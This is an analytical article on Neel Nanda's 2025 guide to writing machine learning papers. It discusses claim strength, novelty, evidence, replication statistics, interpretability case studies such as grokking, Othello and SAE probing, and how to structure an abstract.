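# Neel Nanda's "Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers" (2025)

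## What the post is, and its rule of one to three claims

*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* is a guide to writing machine learning papers. Neel Nanda published it on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, on 12 May 2025. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network works by examining its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers the network computes from a particular input). In *About Me*, Nanda describes the job as reverse engineering the algorithms that a trained network has learned. He also mentors in MATS, a research training programme in AI safety that pairs junior researchers, called scholars or fellows, with experienced ones. He has worked with about 60 scholars, according to his MATS profile, *Neel Nanda*.

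The guide is the last of four posts on how Nanda does research. The first, *How I Think About My Research Process*, divides a project into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, they have no definite hypothesis yet and aim only to gain information. In understanding, they test particular hypotheses until the evidence is convincing, at least to them. In distillation (not the machine learning technique of the same name), they compress the findings into a few claims, test them again to the standard of a more sceptical outsider, and write them up. The guide covers this last stage.

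Nanda bases the advice on supervising more than 20 papers and reading many others. Most of his experience is with interpretability papers. He expects much of the advice to apply to the rest of machine learning and some of it to other fields, though he finds it hard to say. He focuses more on truth-seeking than on getting papers accepted at conferences. He acknowledges that there are reasonable objections to the academic paper as a format, but sets them aside. In a footnote, he calls the advice a "platonic ideal" that he doesn't claim to follow himself, and says he much prefers writing blog posts.

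### Choosing the claims

Nanda calls the core of a paper its narrative, which consists of one to three specific claims, the evidence for them, and the reason a reader should care. Everything else in the paper is there to support the narrative. He does not use "narrative" to mean the story of how the project went.

Nanda argues for the limit on the grounds that readers rarely remember more than a few sentences of a paper. A project produces far more than a paper can convey, including half-followed leads and results that nobody yet understands. Authors can't stop readers from forgetting most of what they write, but they can choose which part to make memorable instead of leaving it to chance. If a paper gives eight findings equal weight, each reader will remember two or three, and perhaps not the ones that matter. Nanda bases the premise about readers on experience and cites no study for it.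 The argument supports making few claims, but doesn't establish three as the limit.

To find the claims, Nanda suggests that researchers ask which result they would most like to show someone, then show people the findings to see what interests them. They can also ask what was hard about the work that perhaps nobody else has done. He counts finding claims as part of research taste, the learned judgement of which problems, experiments and findings are worth pursuing or presenting. For practice, he recommends writing down the narrative of each of several familiar papers and judging its strengths and weaknesses. The claims should be concrete. For example, a researcher might claim that method X is the best approach to task Y by metric Z, or that a technique can fail in a certain scenario under certain conditions. Several claims in one paper should share a theme, because readers find a coherent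 paper easier to understand and pass on.

Nanda thinks authors can start writing once they have learned something insightful that they could make clear to someone else. He suggests that they list what they have learned, go over the list with another person, and ask how comfortable they would be defending the claim that the project has produced real evidence for each item. He admits that beginners find this hard to judge, and advises them to choose projects whose narrative will be fairly obvious, such as a new method beating the best existing one on a stated measure. He also wants authors to recheck their crucial experiments before writing anything, and to switch to writing up the work about a month before a conference deadline.

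Nanda advises cutting whatever does not serve the paper's claims. For each part of the outline, he asks what would go wrong without it, and if the author has no good answer, the part should be cut. Secondary experiments and full technical detail can move to the appendices. He thinks of the main text as the highlights of a much longer paper, and the appendices as the rest. Tacit knowledge, such as a hunch about the big picture or the fiddly steps that made a method work, hardly fits the standard structure, and authors tend to discard it. He would put it in an appendix or an accompanying blog post instead.

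### Five strengths of claim

A claim should be no stronger than its evidence. Nanda lists five forms a claim can take, and research on a phenomenon called self-repair provides examples of three.

An existence-proof claim is that something happens at least once. Nanda's example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, predicts the last word of a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody. The researchers found attention heads (components that move information between words) that copy the right name, Mary, to the output. When they disabled those heads, other heads that don't normally do this took over. This is called self-repair, and one model on one task is enough to show that it occurs. An author may even hand-pick the example, because it doesn't have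 to be typical, but it does have to be trustworthy.

A systematic claim, that the same thing is common, needs much more evidence. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in several families and sizes of model, on general training text instead of one type of sentence. They disabled attention heads one at a time and compared each head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next word with how much that score fell. If a head had contributed 0.5 and the score fell by only 0.2, later parts of the model had made up 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed the effect, which strengthened the claim. The wider evidence also changed the claim, because the repair was incomplete and varied too much from word to word for tidy rules, such as 70% repair for every late head, to hold.

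Rushing and Nanda close with a hedged claim. They offer "preliminary evidence" for the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer refines a running guess at the next word, so later layers would tend to correct earlier damage. Evidence for a hedged claim can be incomplete, but it must still favour the hypothesis over its rivals. The adjective must also match the strength of the evidence, because "compelling" and "tentative" are both hedges but "compelling" implies much stronger evidence.

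A narrow claim is limited to a stated situation. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared two ways of editing the internal record of the board in a small network that plays legal moves in the game Othello. For erasing a disc, adding a single vector left an average of 0.02 errors in the network's predicted moves, against 0.11 for an older, more complicated method. For flipping a disc's colour, the two were about equal, at 0.10 and 0.12. These results support the claim that adding a vector is better for erasing discs in this network, but not the broader claim that it is a better way to edit neural networks. The narrow claim still needs a fair comparison with the alternatives, but only within the stated situation.

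Finally, a guarantee is a claim that something is always true. Nanda includes it for completeness and says he has never seen a convincing one in deep learning. A guarantee requires a proof or an exhaustive check, and exhaustive checks are feasible only in toy cases. For example, a network that adds two numbers modulo 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, so one can test them all, but the guarantee would cover only that trained network.

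Nanda presents the five kinds of claim as a way to adjust confidence, but they do not form a single scale. Existence proofs, systematic claims and guarantees differ in scope, whereas a claim of any scope can be hedged. An author can be quite sure of an existence proof and unsure of a narrow claim, so it would be better to decide separately how far a claim extends and how well the evidence supports it.

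### Novelty and credit

The claims must also be new. Nanda thinks the usual standard for novelty puts too much weight on shininess. His test is whether the results should change the probabilities a reader assigns to propositions they care about.

If readers already give a standard method a 95% chance of working in a standard setting, an experiment that settles the matter yields about 0.29 bits of information on average. If an earlier paper made a weak case for an important claim, and readers think the claim is as likely to be true as false, a decisive replication yields one bit, whichever way it comes out. (These figures are illustrative; Nanda gives none.) So rigorous replications, failed replications of popular papers and negative results on promising ideas all count as novel by his test, although he concedes that many reviewers don't treat them that way. The failure of a method that everyone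 expected to work is very informative in principle, but projects also fail through bad luck or incompetence, so readers need some evidence that the researchers were competent before concluding much from it.

Readers differ in how probable they think a result is, so one that specialists thought obvious may surprise everybody else. Nanda advises authors to state outright, especially in the introduction, what is new in the paper and what is not.

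This took care in his Othello paper because the network was not his. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it on game transcripts, which list only the moves, and never gave it the rules or a view of the board. It still learned to make legal moves. To find out whether it kept track of the board, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes, the simplest kind, had error rates above 20%, while nonlinear probes had error rates below 2%. When Li and colleagues altered the activations to change a disc, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. They concluded that the network had an internal model of the board, apparently not in a simple linear form.

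Nanda and colleagues took the same network and labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by whether it was black or white. With these labels a linear probe was right about 99.5% of the time, against about 75% with black and white, which showed that a linear form did exist. The result bears on a wider and still disputed hypothesis that networks represent features as directions in the space of their activations.

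The credit divides fairly clearly. Li and colleagues trained the network, discovered that it models the board, and showed that its moves depend on that model. Nanda and his co-authors contributed the change of labels, the linear probe and the simpler editing method. They separate the earlier work from their own in the opening sentences of their abstract, and their introduction describes the earlier findings first. They also say that their results do not contradict the earlier ones, which is a little generous, given what Li and colleagues had inferred from the failure of linear probes. In the guide, Nanda recalls having to be careful not to claim anything that was Kenneth Li's. The post misspells Li's name as Lee, so readers could confuse him with Nanda's co-author Andrew Lee.

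Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later extended the experiments to seven language models and again found representations of the board layout inside them. The hypothesis was already well known, but the paper is still novel by Nanda's test because it gives readers more reason to believe that the finding holds beyond one small network.

### The grokking paper as two claims

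As a complete example, Nanda uses another of his own papers, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. A network groks when it first memorises its training examples and then, after much further training, suddenly starts to get unseen examples right. Nanda found the paper hard to write because it was more like two papers under one page limit, and he reduces it to two claims.

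One claim is that the authors fully reverse engineered a tiny transformer that does addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models. As context, the authors had to explain the idea of recovering an algorithm from a network's weights, which few readers knew. Nanda thinks the motivation is fairly obvious, though readers can easily misunderstand the goal.

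The algorithm turns addition into rotation. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, the network represents its inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, then uses trigonometric identities to combine these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b). It scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. It does this at five frequencies at once, and the waves reinforce one another at the correct answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

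The authors gave four lines of evidence. The weights and activations show periodic patterns, the output weights use only these sines and cosines, and simple functions of a single frequency fit most individual neurons. The fourth was ablation, which means removing parts to see which matter. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network significantly worse, while deleting everything except the five cut its loss, the measure of its error, by 70%. Nanda describes the result as a general claim about a specific model.

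The other claim is that the mechanism forms gradually, well before the sudden improvement. The context is grokking, which other researchers had discovered, so the authors had to explain it to newcomers and cite the earlier work without repeating it at length. The motivation is that grokking had surprised many people and turned out to be fairly different from what they thought.

As evidence, Nanda and colleagues devised two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while ordinary performance appears flat. Restricted loss is the network's error when it can use only the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is its error on the training data when it cannot use them, which rises as the network stops relying on memory. The network memorises the training data during the first 1,400 passes through it. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss climbs and restricted loss starts to fall,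 while error on unseen examples stays flat. Error on unseen examples drops only afterwards, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removes the memorised solution.

The advice about a common theme matters here because the claim about training depends on the reverse engineering. Nanda and colleagues could define their progress measures only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network uses. The method is therefore retrospective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field that still gives this account of grokking, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged in the paper that they could not predict when the jump would come.

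The paper's guidance on what to research is more dated than its account of grokking. In December 2025, Nanda and his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems more directly useful for safety. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at the AI company Anthropic.

### The storytelling objection

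Telling scientists to find a good narrative raises an obvious worry, which predates the guide. In *Storytelling*, a column in Nature Methods, Krzywinski and Cairo (2013) urged scientists to build their figures like a story, leave out detail that does not advance the plot, and resist the desire to show all their hard-won data. Three months later the journal printed a reply, *Against storytelling of scientific results* (Katz, 2013).

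Yarden Katz objected that great storytellers embellish and conceal, and plot data in the most persuasive way rather than the most representative. Nearly all experiments in biology, his field, allow several interpretations. A single narrative hides this, even though the discrepancies are often what matters most to anyone planning to follow up the work. He also thought it circular to choose experiments by their importance to the story, because researchers are then deciding what they would like to find before they have found it. He wanted authors to speak of models and the evidence for them, and to discuss models other than their own. The UK Research Integrity Office has published a similar warning, *Resisting the siren song of storytelling in science*, which contrasts storytelling with Registered Reports, where a journal reviews the question and methods before the results exist.

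Nanda says one of the main traps of his own framing is the temptation to ignore inconvenient results. His answer is red-teaming, or deliberately looking for flaws in one's own results or argument. He advises authors to assume they have made a mistake and ask what it is, get experienced colleagues to attack the case, run new experiments on any weakness they find, and discuss the limitations at length. He also tells them to write to inform rather than persuade.

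This is a good answer to the objection that narratives end up false. Nanda also has researchers choose the narrative late, after they have tested their hypotheses, so Katz's circularity should not arise. Beginners are an exception, because Nanda tells them to pick projects whose narrative will be obvious. A student who sets out to show that X beats Y has a reason to defend that story from the first day.

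Red-teaming is a weaker answer to Katz's point about multiple interpretations. A narrative can withstand every objection its authors raise and still leave out results that a rival model would explain better. The authors do the red-teaming themselves, mostly in private, and they also decide which results go in the appendices, which Nanda says few people read. Katz had complained that authors relegate data to a supplement because it deviates from the story. Unlike Registered Reports, red-teaming doesn't bind authors in advance.

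Still, a paper with a strong narrative can include awkward results. In the main text of their Othello paper, Nanda and colleagues reported that late in the game the network often computes its legal moves before it has computed the board state, so the mechanism they had found could not explain the whole model. The rule of one to three claims did not require them to include this result, and the paper would have been tidier without it.

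## The evidence a claim needs

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda judges evidence, like novelty, by whether it should change a reader's beliefs, not by whether it fits the stereotype of a rigorous paper. Evidence often does both. But if reading a few dataset examples by hand is strong evidence for a claim, he wants authors to report that and explain why it is strong. Even a dozen careful experiments don't support a claim if they would have come out the same way were it false.

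Nanda says a good experiment gives very different results depending on which hypothesis is true. In an invented example, a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and an experiment succeeds 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Out of 1,000 such claims, the 100 true ones produce 90 successes and the 900 false ones produce 270, so a success raises the reader's belief to 90 out of 360, or 25%. If the experiment succeeded for only 3% of false claims, they would produce 27 successes, and belief would rise to 90 out of 117, or about 77%. If it instead succeeded for every true claim but still for 30% of false ones, belief would rise only to 27%. Most of Nanda's checks make it harder for a false claim to pass.

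### Checks on an experiment

Nanda thinks many published papers are "basically false or wildly misleading". He wants authors to verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least 75% of them, and to re-implement the key ones from scratch or by a somewhat different route. This catches bugs that rerunning the same code would repeat. The 75% figure is a rule of thumb for which he cites no evidence. Authors can decide what to check first by asking how surprised they would be if a result turned out to be an error, then investigating the parts they are least sure of.

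Checking the sample size and the spread of results guards against noise. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can perform differently, so a method that does slightly better than another in one run may do worse in the next.

If a new method makes three changes to standard practice and researchers test them only together, nobody can tell which changes helped. Nanda recommends ablation studies that remove one change at a time. These can still mislead when two changes do the same job, because removing either one alone makes no difference, so researchers may also need to remove both at once.

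Comparing a new method with a baseline, an existing or simpler method, shows whether the new one is worth using, not just whether it works. The baseline has to be strong. Researchers naturally put more effort into their own technique than into a boring baseline, which might do much better with proper tuning or a better prompt.

Hand-picked examples can make a pattern look more common or cleaner than it is, so Nanda wants authors to show randomly selected ones too, except in existence proofs. He also wants them to record which results they obtained before formulating a claim and which afterwards, because a post-hoc interpretation is weaker evidence than a prediction that could have failed. Sharing code lets readers find mistakes and settle ambiguities in the written methods. Nanda suggests checking that the code runs on a fresh machine, linking to the data and model weights, and adding a notebook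 that demonstrates the main parts.

Nanda prefers one compelling experiment to several mediocre ones, but also says that several distinct lines of evidence can be far better than many similar experiments. These recommendations are compatible. In the invented example, the weaker experiment triples the odds that the claim is true from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. A second experiment of the same strength, with unrelated weaknesses, triples the odds again, raising the probability to 50%. A third raises it to 75%, nearly as high as the single strong experiment did. But if the second experiment shares the first one's flaw and succeeds whenever the first does, the probability stays at 25%.

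Nanda judges whether two experiments are really different by asking how well the result of one predicts the result of the other. Good experiments will tend to agree whenever the claim is true, so his question should be narrowed to how well one result would predict the other if the claim were false.

### What the replication figures support

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Many fields treat p < .05 as significant. Nanda thinks this is too lenient, and in exploratory work he advises scepticism about any result with a p-value of .001 or more, because there are so many possible hypotheses. He warns that in fields such as the social sciences, papers whose central finding has a p-value between .01 and .05 usually fail to replicate. He quotes a study of 103 replication attempts, in which 74% of findings with p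 ≤ .005 replicated, compared with 28% of those between .005 and .05.

The quotation comes from Paul Bogdan's *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, which examines p-values in 240,355 psychology articles. The quoted figures come from *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021), which pooled four projects that had repeated published experiments, typically with larger samples. About half of the 103 findings replicated. Nanda gives the percentages correctly, but his addition of "in psychology" to the quotation is not quite right. Only 64 of the findings came from the psychology projects, while 18 came from experimental economics and 21 from social science experiments published in *Science* and *Nature*.

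The figures also don't match the warning exactly, because Gordon and colleagues divided the findings at p = .005 and gave no separate rate for those between .01 and .05. If findings become less likely to replicate as their p-values rise, the rate in that range should be 28% or lower, so Nanda is probably right, but this is an inference. Bogdan makes the same inference in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, citing Gordon and colleagues for the .01 to .05 range. Some of the failures to replicate may also be false negatives, because two of the four projects had a limited chance of detecting a real effect.

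A separate statistical argument supports the warning. If there is no effect, 4% of tests give a p-value between .01 and .05, and 1% give a lower one. If there is a real effect and the study has 80% power, the figures are about 21% and 59%. A reader who starts out 10% confident that the effect is real should therefore be about 37% confident after a result between .01 and .05, and about 87% confident after a result below .01. This assumes that the researchers ran one test and reported it whatever the outcome.

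Nanda acknowledges that such tests are fairly rare in machine learning. The 74% and 28% should not apply to the field, because they describe experiments on people. A machine learning researcher can often run a model on 100,000 prompts and get a tiny p-value for a trivial difference. That p-value would account for variation between prompts, but not for a bug, a badly tuned baseline or the chance that another model behaves differently.

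The danger of testing many hypotheses does carry over to interpretability. Someone who tests 10,000 irrelevant neurons for a link with a concept can expect about 500 false discoveries at p < .05, and still about 10 at p < .001. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience demonstration in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show activity because the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. It argues that researchers should treat interpretability claims as claims of statistical and causal inference. But it considers the main difficulty to be that, for common questions about a network, a record of the network's computations does not determine a unique explanation, which a stricter threshold would not fix.

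### A correct prediction from the wrong mechanism

Nanda gives an example of this difficulty from his own work. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar mechanisms. Their main example was a small network that takes two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and predicts the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

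The team expected the network to represent each reordering as a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with each candidate answer. Each candidate's score would be a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest for the correct answer. The rotation method that Nanda had found for modular addition is a special case of this algorithm. In the guide, he says he came up with the algorithm before the team had its key evidence, and felt very confident. The paper, however, credits Sam Marks with the core idea and Nanda with developing it into the complete version.

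Four lines of evidence supported the prediction. Traces from two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores, and the same families accounted for almost everything in the weights that encode the inputs. The researchers could also recover the product matrices from the neurons' activity with very small errors. Finally, when they removed the larger family's products from the neurons, the network's loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing, while removing the parts they considered noise did no harm. They repeated the analysis on seven groups of operations and two kinds of network, and concluded that all the networks used this algorithm, although they differed in which matrices they learned.

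*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same setup and reached a different conclusion. It found that the neurons respond to cosets, which are sets of related reorderings. A typical coset contains every reordering that moves a particular object to a particular position. A neuron receives one number from each input, and the two numbers cancel when the combined reordering belongs to its coset. If they don't cancel, the network can rule that coset out. With five objects and five positions, 25 such tests are enough to identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

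Most of the earlier evidence fits this account too. Stander and colleagues proved that if a network counts the cosets shared by the true answer and a candidate, its scores will correlate with the traces. Removing the relevant weights would damage the network under either account. Stander and colleagues could not find the stored matrices or the matrix multiplication, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number.

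They also ran an experiment for which the accounts predict different results. The network's neurons normally turn negative inputs into zero. If all that matters is whether the two numbers cancel, using the absolute value instead should work at least as well. This change reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

The coset account was also incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both teams had missed. Each matrix permutes a small, fixed set of vectors, and the network computes with pairs of vectors from this set. This explains why the neurons are related both to the matrices and to cosets.

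To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a trained network without trying every input. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks they tested, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence against it, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may have been too pessimistic. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction, so the original interventions had given only weak support for that explanation.

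Nanda writes that the later explanation "was what was actually occurring". Wu and colleagues are more cautious and claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined.

Making a prediction in advance prevents researchers from fitting an explanation to results they have already seen, but a rival explanation may predict the same results. The four lines of evidence would have been very unlikely in a network without this mathematical structure, but quite likely in one that used the structure differently. They were also less independent than they seemed, because the coset mechanism could produce most of them at once. To separate the explanations, someone had to think of the rival and find a case where the two predicted different results. Red-teaming may reveal such a rival, but Nanda accepts that after a reasonable effort authors may have to move on and risk having missed one.

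Chughtai and colleagues did report a clue in the original paper, although it went against their expectations. The networks learned one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues could explain this because, under their account, the smallest complete mechanism needs 25 neurons for the more common family and 100 for the other. Nanda also encouraged the criticism, and Stander and colleagues thank him for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

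### Sparse autoencoders against strong baselines

Nanda says weak baselines are especially common in mechanistic interpretability. We can test this claim against research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. Nobody knows the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers had mostly judged SAEs by indirect measures, such as how accurately the features reconstruct the activations.

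In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, with Nanda as senior author, tested SAEs on a practical job. They trained probes to do 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The baseline probes used the activations directly, with five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and ten settings for each.

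The researchers simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, then measured that method on test data, with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also gave no consistent advantage in any of the harder conditions where readable features might have helped: very few training examples, uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data of a different kind from the training data. In one task, a feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

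A weaker baseline could make SAEs look much better. When all probes used only the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each text, SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. When only the SAE probes could use every token, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could use every token too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that they wanted SAEs to succeed and were repeatedly misled by promising results, until they looked hard for a strong baseline and the gains disappeared.

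Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported similar results from Google DeepMind in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, using 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 from different datasets. The test set included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on this test set. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes did well on familiar kinds of data but distinctly worse on the new kinds. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

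These studies support Nanda's complaint about weak baselines in SAE probing, but they don't measure how common the problem is in the rest of interpretability. They also aren't fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. Both studies use tasks with labelled examples, where an ordinary probe learns exactly what to look for, so they are weaker evidence about using SAEs to discover something unexpected. Smith and colleagues found SAEs helpful for spotting misleading patterns in their own data, such as formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries with SAEs, then found that they could also make them with logistic regression.

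The DeepMind team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues said their probing results alone would not have justified this, and that they also relied on negative results from several other projects and the shortage of convincing successes.

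## Writing for readers who stop early

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda assumes that many people see a paper's title, fewer read the abstract, some read the introduction or skim the figures, and people only occasionally read the whole thing. Evidence can't change the minds of people who don't read about it, so he plans both the drafting and the layout of a paper around readers who stop early.

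### From bullet points to prose

Nanda advises authors to compress a project before they expand it. They might explain it aloud to someone and ask that person to repeat it back, or plan a talk about it. They should end up with the narrative in bullet points, ideally with one to three key experiments per claim. Nanda then has them look for flaws in this short version, for instance by asking whether the claim could be false even if the evidence is true. They also write down how a reader might misunderstand the work or conclude too much from it.

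From these bullet points they outline the introduction, covering what the claims are, which parts are new, why they matter and roughly why they are true. Next they outline the whole paper, with enough about the experiments to convince a sceptical reader, and plan the figures. They then collect the main results and draft the figures, ideally before writing any prose, so they can still fill a gap in the evidence. After that they write a full draft and edit it repeatedly. They stop to reread and get feedback after every step.

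Nanda finds it much faster to comment on an outline than on eight pages of dense prose. In an outline, a mentor can see every claim next to its support, and may be able to correct a mistake by changing one line. In a full draft, the same mistake also has to be fixed in the abstract, the captions and the results. Farquhar (2024), in *How to Write ML Papers*, recommends a similar procedure for the same reason. He outlines the sections, then the paragraphs, then the ideas within each paragraph, and asks his team for comments at each level. Authors without a mentor can swap drafts with someone else who is writing a paper.

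Nanda wants authors to start a month before the deadline, partly to leave time for feedback. If colleagues take three days to reply, waiting for comments on five successive versions takes half the month. He also warns that rushing one step can waste a lot of time at the next.

Some researchers start writing much earlier. In *Writing a good scientific paper*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer vision researcher Michael Black tells his students that they can write an introduction before they have any results. He sketches the figures he expects on a whiteboard and puts photographs of the sketches in the draft, which helps him see which experiments are critical. Nicholas Carlini (2026) says in *How to win a best paper award* that before doing the research, he often writes the conclusion he could draw if every experiment went as he hoped. If he has nothing to say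 beyond repeating the results, he drops the project.

This is a stricter test of whether a paper is worth writing than Nanda's, which requires only an insight that others can follow. Carlini starts about five times as many papers as he finishes, and he abandons some that are working but won't matter much. Black looks for a "nugget", the insight that makes an unsolved problem solvable, as distinct from the technical method built on it. A failed replication would rarely contain a nugget, though Nanda might think it well worth publishing. Drafting the conclusion first is also risky because it gives researchers a result to hope for, which was Katz's objection to storytelling. If everyone dropped disappointing projects, the literature would consist mostly of successes, though Carlini does suggest salvaging such projects as workshop papers or blog posts.

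Carlini and Black are also stricter than Nanda about how many ideas go into a paper. Carlini allows exactly one. Black says that if authors put two big ideas in one paper, people will remember only one, and that he has made this mistake himself. By their rule, Nanda's grokking paper should probably have been two papers.

### The equal-time rule

Nanda says he is only half joking when he advises authors to spend about the same amount of time on each of the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else. He reasons that each part gets about the same total attention, measured as the number of readers multiplied by the time each spends reading it. The invented numbers below show how this could happen.

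| Part | Readers | Minutes each | Reader-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Introduction | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Figures | 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Everything else | 25 | 40 | 1,000 |

An author with 40 hours to write a paper would then spend ten on an abstract of perhaps 200 words. The title might deserve an equal share, since 10,000 people reading it for six seconds each also spend 1,000 minutes in total. Nanda says in a footnote that he hasn't worked out how to spend 20% of his time on a title.

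Nanda cites no data on how people read papers, and the result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Carlini guesses that one person reads a paper's content for every hundred who read its title. At that rate, this example would have 100 thorough readers instead of 25, and "everything else" would get 4,000 reader-minutes, more than the other three parts combined.

Even if the total reading times are equal, the rule works only if an hour of polishing improves every minute of reading by the same amount. Suppose an author has already spent several hours on the abstract, and another hour would make each minute of reading it 1% more useful. An hour on a neglected methods section might make each minute there 5% more useful. If readers spend 1,000 minutes on each, the gain is equivalent to 10 minutes of reading for the abstract and 50 for the methods, so the author should work on the methods.

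Bau Lab's *Week 11*, a lesson on paper writing from an interpretability course, describes a similar pyramid of readers but calls the few who read every word the most important, because they include the reviewers. But readers confused by the abstract may stop reading there. The rule is most useful for correcting the habits of authors who write the abstract in the last hour before the deadline.

### The abstract

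Nanda writes abstracts for someone who has no idea what the paper is about. The first sentence states something uncontroversially true that identifies the area of machine learning, and the second presents a problem or something unknown. The third gives the main contribution, even if that loses some nuance, and an optional fourth clarifies what it means. Each of the next few sentences covers one important experiment or further claim, and the abstract should include a concrete number somewhere. The last one or two sentences explain why the work matters and how strong the evidence is, for example whether this is a preliminary step or a method people should now use.

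His case study is the abstract of a paper he co-wrote, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). It has nine sentences, which fit the formula closely:

1. Developers train chat models to follow instructions but refuse harmful requests. This is the uncontroversial opening.
2. Researchers understand little about how refusal works inside the models. This is the gap.
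3. A "one-dimensional subspace" mediates refusal in 13 open-source chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. This is the main claim, with its concrete numbers.
4. The fourth sentence explains what the claim means in terms of what the researchers observed in each model, so it serves as both clarification and evidence.
5. The fifth introduces a second contribution, a practical application of the finding.
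6. The sixth compares that application with an existing alternative.
7. The seventh adds a third contribution, a further analysis of the models' internals.
8. The eighth draws a lesson about the weakness of current safety training.
9. The last draws a broader one about the usefulness of understanding a model's internals.

The abstract follows Nanda's advice on plain language less well. "One-dimensional subspace" in the third sentence means the same as "single direction" in the title and fourth sentence, but a newcomer has to work that out. The abstract also does not explain terms such as "rank-one weight edit". The eighth sentence generalizes about current safety training, although the models in the study were all open-source. Black would also object to the verb "showcases" in the last sentence, because he thinks results should test a method, not sell it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large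 Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later called the single-direction account "incomplete", because different kinds of refusal correspond to different directions. However, these directions mainly affect how a model refuses, not whether it does.

Farquhar would have started this abstract at its third sentence. In his formula, authors first state what they have achieved, then why it is hard and important, how they did it, and what evidence they have, including their most remarkable number. This spares specialists two sentences they don't need, but makes the abstract harder to follow for people who don't yet know what "refusal" means here, who are the readers Nanda has in mind. Carlini usually begins with the topic and the problem, but starts with the result when the topic is already familiar or the paper is for a very specific audience.

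### The rest of the paper

Nanda thinks of the introduction as a longer abstract. It has paragraphs on the context, the technical background, the main claim, the best evidence for it and the implications, followed by a bulleted list of contributions. He doesn't mind repetition, because he thinks readers remember a complex idea better if they meet it in several forms. Farquhar again wants the achievement first. He says he loses interest in opening paragraphs about how important the field is, and skips them.

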